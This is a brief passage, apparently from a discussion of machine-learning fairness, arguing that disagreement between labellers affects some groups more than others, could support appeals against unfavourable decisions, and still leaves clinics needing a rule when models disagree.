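If this share were 5% in one group and 20% in another, the choice of labellers would matter four times as often for the second group. Someone who got an unfavourable answer could also cite the disagreement to challenge it. This approach requires a second round of labelling and a longer explanation, and a clinic deciding whether to refer a patient would still need a rule for cases where its models disagree.
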